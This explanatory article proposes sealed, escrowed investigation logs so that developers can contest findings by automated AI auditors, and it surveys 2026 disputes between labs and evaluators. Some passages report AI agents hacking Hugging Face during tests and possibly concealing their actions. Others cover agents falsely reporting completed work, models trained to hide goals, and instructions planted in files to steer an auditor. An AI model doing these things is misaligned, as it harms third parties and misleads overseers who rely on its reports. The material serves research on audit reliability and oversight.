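# Sealed investigation logs and escrowed evidence for contesting automated AI audit findings

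## What is a sealed investigation log, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A sealed investigation log is a full record of an automated audit that stays encrypted unless someone disputes the audit's result. It is meant for audits in which an AI system examines a company's or state's models, code or records inside a locked-down computer and releases only a short conclusion. If the audited party contests that conclusion, a neutral person, panel or court opens the record, examines how the AI system reached it, and rules on the dispute. The arrangement combines fairly recent cryptography with much older practices of arms inspectors and courts. Most of its parts already exist, but only separately.

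### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a law forbids developers to train AI models on a set of stolen hospital records, and a regulator suspects that a developer called Tarn trained its newest model on them. Tarn will not let inspectors read its training data or code. The regulator recognises the stolen records by a secret list of telltale entries, which it will not show Tarn because Tarn could then delete those entries and keep the rest. So the two sides let an AI system examine the list and Tarn's data and code inside Tarn's data centre. Nine hours later, it releases one sentence, saying that the developer trained on prohibited data.

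Tarn denies it. Its engineers suspect that the system mistook a blocklist for the training data. The blocklist contains excerpts from the hospital records, and Tarn keeps it so that a filter can remove matching text from its training data. The engineers cannot check whether this happened because the sentence doesn't name a file.

The AI system here is an auditing agent, which means it chooses its own next steps as it investigates, such as which folder to list, which file to open and what to search for. Its conclusion is called the finding. Tarn is the developer, and the regulator is the overseer, the party on whose behalf the audit runs. An overseer can also be a treaty body or an outside evaluator.

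The agent runs on Tarn's machines, so Tarn's administrators could read the regulator's list out of memory or secretly edit the agent. A secure enclave, a region of a computer that the processor isolates, is meant to prevent both. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so that even the operating system cannot read it, and takes a measurement of the code inside. The regulator then remotely requests an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of exactly which code the enclave is running. It includes a fresh random number for the processor to sign together with the measurement, so that Tarn cannot pass off an old statement as a new one.

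That measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. Forging one takes brute force. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) estimate that for a sound hash *n* bits long, finding two messages with the same fingerprint takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, and finding a message to fit a given fingerprint takes about 2^n. Modern hashes have 256 or 512 bits, which makes both infeasible.

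Hashes also let Tarn commit to its records without revealing them. Before the audit, Tarn joins a random number *r* to its records *m*, hashes the two together, and publishes the result, *c* = H(*r*‖*m*), which is called a commitment. If Tarn later reveals *r* and *m*, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*. Altered records would not match. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents and testing each guess against *c*. However, Tarn can still refuse to reveal the records, and it can commit to false records in the first place.

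Evidence escrow means keeping evidence, or the keys to it, with someone who may release it only on agreed conditions. The arbiter is the neutral person, panel or court that may open the log and rule on the dispute.

### Why the finding is hard to contest

Tarn would be in a better position with a fixed test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system for such tests in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The auditor and model provider load a model, a benchmark and the audit code into enclaves rented from Amazon, and publish the attested score. Running the benchmark in an enclave cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip. The attestation settles whether the enclave ran the right code, so a provider unhappy with its score is left to argue about whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

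*Auditor in a Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing*, a post with a working demonstration, takes prior agreement further by having both parties sign a plan that lists all the code word for word and every instruction to the language model. In its worked example, an AI lab may ask only what share of a user's chat messages concerns work. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a related demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code together before it accessed anyone's private data.

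Nobody could have signed such a plan for the search at Tarn, because the agent chooses its second step after seeing the result of its first. Attestation still proves that the agreed agent ran, but it would look the same whether or not the agent had read the documentation that explains the blocklist. Such an agent can take many steps that nobody agreed to in advance. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), an agent of this kind helped answer five questions about each of 21 published codebases and made between 204 and 1,046 requests for files, listings and searches per codebase. A mistake in any of these requests could affect the verdict.

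A mathematical proof would be better than an agent's opinion, if one were available. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that the properties people most want to check, such as compliance with a data-handling policy, are too open-ended to encode in that form, and describes a language model inside an enclave as the alternative. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, make the general case for using a capable model as the trusted third party. They also concede that the guarantees of this approach are heuristic, and partly must be, because a question in ordinary language may not correspond to any precise mathematical function. The law in the invented case has this problem, because it is unclear whether Tarn "trained on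 prohibited data" if it trained its filter to recognise the hospital records. Even if the enclave works perfectly, the agent can still answer that question in a way a court would reject.

Shumailov and colleagues say the parties should ideally agree beforehand on the model, the prompt and the permitted inputs and outputs. An open-ended audit depends on the model having some discretion over which queries to run. The researchers allow for this but ask for care in balancing it against transparency.

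### Four ways to respond

If the regulator published the agent's reasoning, it would also disclose the material quoted there, including Tarn's training recipe, lines from patients' files, entries from the regulator's list, and perhaps a weakness in Tarn's internal systems. Harack observes that companies fear losing the insights behind their competitive advantage, while states fear that rivals will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems. Disclosure can also make tests less useful to overseers, since a developer who knows a test in detail can prepare for that test alone. Reuters reports in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

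Full disclosure would give Tarn, and everyone else, the best chance of finding the agent's mistake, but it cannot be undone. Once the reference list is public, the regulator cannot use it on the next developer, and developers who saw this happen to Tarn will presumably resist the same treatment.

The other extreme is to release only a bare verdict. This requires few resources and reveals very little. *Auditor in a Box* points out that a simple output filter can limit the release to one bit per run, whatever the model does inside. That may be enough for routine monitoring, where a flag only prompts a conversation. It is a poor basis for a fine, because the limit that protects Tarn's secrets also hides the error from Tarn and leaves outsiders with no more reason to believe the regulator than to believe the company.

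The parties could instead run a fresh audit. *Auditor in a Box* demonstrates a version of this, an appeal in which the accused party proposes a correction to its data or a second question, and the enclave evaluates it. The reasoning is that a false alarm implies exonerating evidence somewhere, which the accused has every motive to produce. That is persuasive when the accused knows what set off the alarm, but Tarn is guessing. If it is right about the blocklist, one further question may clear it, but if the agent was looking at something else, the appeal won't address what caused the alarm.

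Repeating the whole investigation removes the guesswork, but it only shows whether a second search gets the same result. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) notes that agents' outputs are not reproducible bit for bit on the hardware they run on, so its proposed guarantee covers what a system logged at the time, not re-execution. If the second audit cleared Tarn, nobody would know which audit was wrong. Without a commitment made before the first audit, nobody would know whether Tarn had cleaned up its storage between the two, either.

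A sealed log keeps the first investigation available for inspection without showing it to the public or, necessarily, to the other side. An arbiter could check whether the agent opened the blocklist's documentation and how it interpreted it. The drawback is that a single file holds both parties' secrets, and somebody has to guard it for as long as a dispute remains possible. The parties must trust the arbiter, the holders of the keys, and the hardware. Harack judges today's hardware enclaves probably good enough for commercial models, but would not assume that they can keep state secrets from a determined great power.

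A log can also be authentic but unhelpful. The stated purpose of *AuditWeave* (2026), a software library for recording AI-assisted work, is to document a process, not to judge whether it was correct. A log can also pass authenticity checks despite omissions and fabrications, so who writes it matters at least as much as how it is sealed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 28 omissions and fabrications were injected into the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. Cryptographic checks on that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

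### The arrangement in six steps

The sequence below combines separate proposals; no single published design contains all of it.

1. **Commit to the material.** Tarn publishes a commitment to its training data, code and job records, and the regulator publishes one to its reference list, so that neither can substitute something else later. If Tarn arranges the fingerprints in a tree, each upper one covering the two beneath it, it can later reveal one file and prove that the file belonged to the original set without revealing the others. Philippe and colleagues designed such a tree for a state's list of nuclear sites.

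2. **Investigate.** Both sides check the attestation. The agent then searches, and only the finding leaves the enclave.

3. **Record.** Software in the enclave writes the investigation log: the agent's instructions, the files it read, its tool calls and their results, its written reasoning and its verdicts. The entries form a hash chain, in which each fingerprint covers the one before it, so that a later edit shows.

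4. **Seal.** The enclave encrypts the log and publishes a commitment to it. Publication matters because, as *AuditWeave* warns, whoever controls the storage could otherwise alter an entry and recompute the entire chain. The decryption key goes into escrow, possibly as a threshold key, which *n* holders share so that any *k* of them, and no fewer, can use it.

5. **Dispute.** Within an agreed period Tarn files its objection, that the agent confused a blocklist with training data.

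6. **Open and rule.** The key holders unlock the log for the arbiter, who checks it against the published commitment. The arbiter may read it alone, as a judge does in an in camera review, the private examination of evidence that the public and often one party may not see. Tarn might receive a gist, a summary that tells it enough to answer. The arbiter might also order a replay, running all or part of the recorded investigation again to see whether it gives the same result, before upholding or striking out the finding.

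Prototypes exist for much of the first four steps. Rowstron's prototype comes closest to combining them. It fingerprints files in advance, keeps a chained transcript and encrypts a log of the whole session. But the test machine had no enclave hardware, so Rowstron emulated it, and the audited party holds the key to the log. Tarn could therefore open a log that helped it and leave a damaging one encrypted. Outside auditing, *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that seals complete agent sessions with a signature and a trusted timestamp and records them in a tamper-evident log. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running generative models in enclaves so that several parties can verify what the models computed.

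The fifth step exists in part. The *Auditor in a Box* demonstration runs in a real enclave and keeps a ledger of appeals, but it follows a plan signed in advance and has no outside arbiter. Its builders warn that it is not yet secure because anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented deployment of all six steps together, and no known prototype in which an arbiter unseals the log of a disputed AI audit and rules on it.

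## How are disputes over AI audit findings handled now?

Developers and outside evaluators mostly handle disputes over audit findings in private. They agree on terms before the work starts, then negotiate over the draft before anyone else reads it. If they cannot agree, either can complain in public, but usually nobody outside the two organisations has both the evidence and the authority to decide who is right.

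The disputes that became public in 2026 were mainly about access (what the evaluator may examine) and publication (what the evaluator may make public). Disputes about whether a finding is correct are harder to see because the parties can deal with them during drafting. People ran the evaluations in the cases below, sometimes with a great deal of help from AI agents, and none of the cases involved an enclave that released only a verdict.

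Many findings get no public response. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, but a reader can't tell whether silence means agreement, a fix or indifference.

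### Who controls the report

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies, with much the same access as the companies' own risk teams. According to Reuters, he said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, both companies privately wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

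The companies say they fear that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to a rival, so the talks covered having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew of past dealings with the labs, told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A redaction can therefore damage a report even if everyone acts in good faith.

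Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods and findings and what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may disclose that it made large cuts. Contract terms also vary. Stan mentions one contract, seen by Reuters, which states that the labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

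Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that, under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks reserving any such right in a first proposal already loses the argument for safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

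The promise not to cut unfavourable findings is at least clear, but readers cannot check whether it has been kept. A gap in a report looks the same whether the missing text was a trade secret or an unfavourable finding, and the evaluator who knows which it was may not be free to explain.

The timing of publication is also negotiable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 principles for assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense when a finding describes a flaw that attackers could use, but it also gives the developer a chance to prepare its response before the public learns of the finding.

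### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented example of this kind of negotiation followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while attempting hacking tests. OpenAI invited in two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in detail.

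The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They were limited to seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, and chose the dates the investigation would cover. The researchers' scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

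Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves.

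No law required OpenAI to allow any of this. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe it as the only external investigation of the breach. They also say the incident did not trigger California's reporting law, SB 53, which covers a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

METR and OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Between August 1 and August 21, the investigators submitted six versions of the report, and OpenAI responded with four rounds of feedback, most of which included redactions. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked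 the paraphrases. The two sides also looked for wording to describe what OpenAI had cut. According to a statement on the cover, no unmarked redaction was important to the conclusions.

That statement is useful, but readers must still take some results on trust. For example, the investigators estimated that container resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board. They believe this figure overstates the loss of relevant activity, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations has a reason to avoid disputes with them over its reports.

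One disagreement during the drafting was factual. The investigators doubted that their first 285 or so transcripts covered most of the attack. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and judged that 15 concerned Hugging Face, but could find the writers of only three of these in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and found the writers of a quarter of them. OpenAI's figures were somewhat higher than the investigators' own, but still showed that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI invited the team back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which it had already shared. METR believes that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message board activity.

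Both sides could run the same test on the same records, so neither had to defer to the other's judgment. That depended on OpenAI's willingness to share more of the records, which stayed with OpenAI when the investigators left. While off site, the investigators pieced together an agent's message from two fragments and could not go back to check that they had done it correctly. Their account of the early searches ends with "some other sweeps we no longer recall". A complete log would preserve the details of those sweeps, which could matter if someone challenged an early result.

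### Apollo Research and OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot of embedded assessments with the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for dispute resolution and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

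Apollo Research tests whether AI models work against the people overseeing them. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months inside OpenAI. They would examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

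By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both sides. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo. Its researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

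If Meinke's description is accurate, the access is much narrower than either announcement suggested. OpenAI had promised selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and records from its monitoring systems. But Apollo had announced "scoped rules of access", and Chen referred to "initial access", so more may follow. Meinke and Chen may partly be disagreeing about what comes first. Deciding between their accounts would require the agreement and the correspondence about it.

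Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one private route for handling disputes about access, redactions or other conditions. Transluce first raises them with a contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or approach the committee directly. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions and a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will receive the complete version.

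This is better than an informal understanding, and the committee may well overrule OpenAI's managers. But the committee is still part of one side's corporate structure, and the escalation route does not expressly cover whether a finding is correct.

Apollo negotiated a different safeguard, the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such a right lets an evaluator warn readers that it saw too little, but doesn't require the developer to show more.

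### What the rules give a developer who disagrees

A developer that wants to contest a finding needs a chance to respond before the finding has consequences, evidence that someone was required to keep, and a neutral forum. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing all three.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model, itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 94 gives the model's provider the procedural rights that companies already have under EU product-safety enforcement. Under those rules, the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, give the company at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.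 Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

So a developer in the EU has a right to respond and a neutral forum. A verdict like the one against Tarn, the developer in the invented case, would probably fail the requirement to state exact grounds because it does not identify any files.

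The current process is weakest on evidence, because nothing in Article 92 itself requires the AI Office to keep a full record of how an evaluation produced its result. EU competition law, by contrast, obliges the Commission to record certain interviews. Article 78 protects trade secrets and source code, and also requires authorities to delete data they no longer need. A sealed log would therefore need a clear rule that it remains necessary for as long as an appeal is possible. The Commission could write this rule, since both Article 92 and Article 101 provide for more detailed procedural rules.

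American developers have much less to invoke. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A commitment to hire an auditor does not in itself create a right to answer the auditor's findings, a duty to keep evidence or a forum for disputing them. OpenAI presents its embedded pilot as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this plausible but points out that the pilot falls short of Altman's earlier pledge.

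The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would go further. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer (December 2026). The bill is not law, so for now it gives developers no right to respond, imposes no duty to keep evidence and creates no forum for disputes. If it passed and the regulator blocked a model, the developer could presumably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts generally review such decisions on the record that the agency had before it, so they would have very little to review if an automated evaluation recorded only a verdict.

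Evaluators have also been writing their own standards. AEF-1, from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the minimum conditions for an evaluation. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which helps readers decide how much weight a report deserves. This documentation does not give the developer a hearing, preserve the evidence or provide a judge.

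*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. It also recommends that audits be traceable and, where feasible, reproducible, which implies keeping good records. The public could receive a redacted report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full one. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. This new body could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation, but that is a different job from ruling on whether a particular disputed finding is true. A developer can rely on these recommendations only if a contract or a law adopts them.

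### Which disputes a sealed log could help with

A sealed log would do little to settle the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI, because it could prove what Apollo requested and what OpenAI refused, but not what OpenAI had agreed to provide, which is what they disagree about. Research on what auditors need is probably more useful for access disputes in general. Goyal and colleagues ran simulated audits with different amounts of model access, data and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for measuring a classifier's bias between two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer that substituted one response for another. An evaluator could use results like these to decide when to accept less access because something else makes up for it, and when to refuse.

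Sealed evidence is more promising for disputes over publication. The evaluator could seal its unredacted report and the underlying evidence, and publish a commitment to both, before the developer proposed any cuts. An arbiter could later compare the sealed report with the public one and check whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or only unfavorable findings. That would make Amodei's rule enforceable. A log can't settle what should happen when a passage contains both, so the arbiter would still have to decide.

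A log is most useful when the parties disagree about whether a finding is true. METR and OpenAI could resolve their disagreement over the missing transcripts because both had the records and neither had much to lose by testing them. Tarn and its regulator have neither shared records nor such low stakes, so without the log an arbiter could only choose between their two accounts.

The log would supply evidence, but someone would still need the authority to rule on it. In the EU, the Court of Justice already has that authority over fines. In a private pilot, the contract would have to name an arbiter, perhaps one of the appeal boards that researchers have proposed, and bind both sides to its decision.

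## In what ways can an automated auditor's finding be wrong?

An auditing agent can misread a file, invent evidence, miss an explanation or apply the wrong rule. It can also give an answer it would not repeat on a second run, follow instructions that someone planted in the files, or report something false on purpose. Each error needs a different check. An arbiter can catch a misreading by opening the same file, but can't tell from one log whether another run would have reached a different finding. The table applies this grouping to Tarn, the developer in the invented case. No published study sorts the errors this way, so the grouping is an inference from the research below.

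| Error | How it could happen to Tarn | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread evidence | The agent opens the blocklist and takes it for training data | Comparing the logged file with the agent's account of it |
| Invented evidence | The agent cites a training job that appears in no tool result | Tracing each claim to a logged result |
| Missing context | The agent never opens the blocklist's documentation | Tarn's explanation and the files the agent did not read |
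| Wrong standard | The agent counts training a filter as training on the records | A ruling on what the law means |
| Instability | A second run on the same files clears Tarn | Repeated runs |
| Planted text | A file contains an instruction to report a violation | The logged text, and a run without it |
| Deliberately false finding | Hidden training makes the agent accuse Tarn whatever it finds | Perhaps nothing in the log; runs with unrelated models may help |

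### A test on 21 codebases

Rowstron's prototype, tested in April 2026, produced examples of most of these errors. Rowstron asked five questions about each of the 21 codebases: whether the code implemented the accompanying paper, whether the paper's results seemed to come from the code, whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. A second AI tool, Gemini CLI, then answered the same questions with full access to the code. Its answers conflicted with 11 of the original 105, all on the last three questions. In three of the 11, the one-word answers matched and only the supporting claims differed.

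Four disagreements concerned cryptography, and in all four the agent answered that the code did not implement it correctly. The agent reported insecure custom cryptography in bpftime, but Gemini CLI found only a standard library, used correctly. In FwdLLM, Gemini CLI found no sign of the custom cryptography or security flaws that the agent described. The agent also warned about random number generators in NanoFlow that Gemini CLI considered appropriate for their actual purpose, machine learning, so the agent seems to have had the facts right but applied the wrong standard.

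For StreamBox, the agent correctly noticed that the code did not implement the paper, but then called the same code complete and tested, probably because it kept no memory between questions. Gemini CLI, which had all the questions at once, found that the source files were empty skeletons.

Gemini CLI can be wrong too, so some of these 11 disagreements may be its errors rather than the agent's. It ran on the same underlying model as the agent, had the agent's verdicts to compare with its own, and needed hints from a person when it tried to read too much at once. The two could easily have made the same mistakes in the other 94 answers, where they agreed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to only about two independent votes. Rowstron inspected the unexpected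 answers to the first two questions and thought they were right, but did not check every statement by hand.

Rowstron also repeated the audit with a randomly chosen wrong paper. All 42 answers to the two questions about the paper were correctly "no". The other three questions do not mention the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of 63 (29%) changed: six on completeness, four on quality and eight on cryptography. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers.

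The changes affected 15 of the 21 codebases, and five of the answers on cryptography switched outright between "yes" and "no". Rowstron reads the changed answers as borderline cases and suggests asking for probabilities instead. Since each version of the audit ran only once, the results can't separate the effect of the wrong paper from ordinary variation between runs, and either would worry a developer facing a fine.

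### What a reader of the log could catch

Invented evidence should be among the easier errors to expose if the arbiter starts from the tool results rather than the agent's summary. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report finishing a task when the state of the system shows otherwise. On one set of tasks, such false reports accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion. In conversational tasks, AI judges often mistook the agents' confident closing messages for evidence of success. An auditing agent could likewise report a check it never completed.

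People also struggle to tell whether an agent has checked its work. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), human annotators read records of agents' actions and judged whether each agent had genuinely verified its answer. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Missing context is harder to find because the log covers only what the agent saw. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which 82 readings may have been incomplete. Of these, 74 stopped exactly at the tool's size limit. A hash of a truncated file is still valid, so cryptographic checks would pass even if the missing part cleared the developer. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

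Some disputes are about the standard, and more evidence won't settle them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person and an AI judge each assessed whether an agent had edited files when asked only to answer questions, and they agreed on only seven of ten cases. The person had ignored edits that seemed immaterial, but the written standard counted any edit. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), human review of 25 apparent false alarms by AI judges found that 22 were valid detections of a different error, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. An arbiter in Tarn's case would have to decide exactly what the agent was supposed to look for before deciding whether it was wrong.

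Text planted to mislead the auditing agent leaves a trace, because the agent has to read it. Rowstron's design fixes each file's fingerprint before the audit, so a developer that plants instructions also leaves evidence of it. A developer would normally plant them to get a clean result. The overseer could presumably hide an instruction in its own reference list to get the opposite result, so the log needs to include both sides' material.

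Text can mislead an automated auditor without being malicious. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents filed reports and another AI audited them. In the 7,996 cases where there was no defect and every agent stayed silent, the auditor accused no one. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor accused an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with one model running the supply chain and 62.6% with another.

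Instructions can have the same effect. In an earlier run, Arslan's prompt wrongly told the auditor that a defect existed, and the auditor agreed in 62.3% and 83.3% of the defect-free cases in which the agents had stayed silent. Arslan regards this as compliance with the prompt rather than fabrication, but the accused party would face a false finding either way. A regulator that already suspects Tarn could write such a prompt without meaning to. The arbiter could spot it in the logged instructions and ask for a run with neutral wording.

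### How often auditing agents are wrong

Most published tests measure missed problems. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, tested an agent on a model that researchers had trained to hide a goal. The agent found the goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to stick to early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. A second agent built tests that distinguished models with and without a planted behaviour in 88% of runs. A third found seven of ten planted behaviours, but also produced many transcripts that were suspicious and no more than that, which a person had to review.

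*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by ordinary questioning and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Another tool was Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which one AI model simulates situations for the model under test and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Giving the agent Petri's results lowered its success rate slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which matched few of the hidden behaviours, and the agent relied too heavily on the results.

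AuditBench provides little evidence about false accusations. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right, so wrong guesses were not penalized, and every model had a hidden behavior to find. The errors that Sheshadri and colleagues describe would still matter in a dispute. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following up. In another case, the agent had an accurate description of a model growing increasingly enthusiastic, but misread it as flattery. A better test for disputes would include targets without faults, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does by giving AI reviewers 45 copies of papers with inserted errors and 15 clean ones.

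In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured false positives for an agent that looked for customers who had fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own data) to remove its safeguards. The agent examined eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones 20 times each, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%, and 60.1% at 5%.

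The 1% false alarm rate comes from only 100 audits of harmless models, so it represents about one false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with the same tools fell to 6.2%. Some false alarms were also debatable. One harmless model, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally answered dangerous requests, though not very usefully. A strong auditor can push even a harmless model into misbehaving, so it is hard to say what the customer did wrong.

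Repeated runs can make findings more or less reliable, depending on how the overseer uses them. Egler and colleagues had one agent review ten earlier audits before giving its own score. This caught 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. But an overseer could keep running the agent until it made an accusation. With a 5% false positive rate and independent runs, 20 runs would produce at least one false accusation 64% of the time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated alignment audits repeated that many times. An arbiter would therefore need to know about every run, not just the one behind the finding.

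### Why most findings could be wrong

If violations are rare, even an accurate agent will mostly accuse innocent developers. Suppose an overseer runs 1,000 checks and ten involve a real violation. An agent that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 innocent cases will produce, on average, 9.5 correct findings and 49.5 false ones, so only 16% of its findings will be right. The other rows below apply Egler and colleagues' measured rates to the same 1,000 checks.

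| Violations caught | False positive rate | Right findings | Wrong findings | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 60.1% | 5% | 6.0 | 49.5 | 11% |
| 56.2% | 1% | 5.6 | 9.9 | 36% |

In the first row, the arbiter should expect about 50 disputes if only wrongly accused developers object, and 59 if every accused developer does. It would overturn most of the findings it examined even though the agent was right in 95% of all checks. Each dispute could also require opening a log that contains many secrets, so routine audits would need a less burdensome way to screen findings first.

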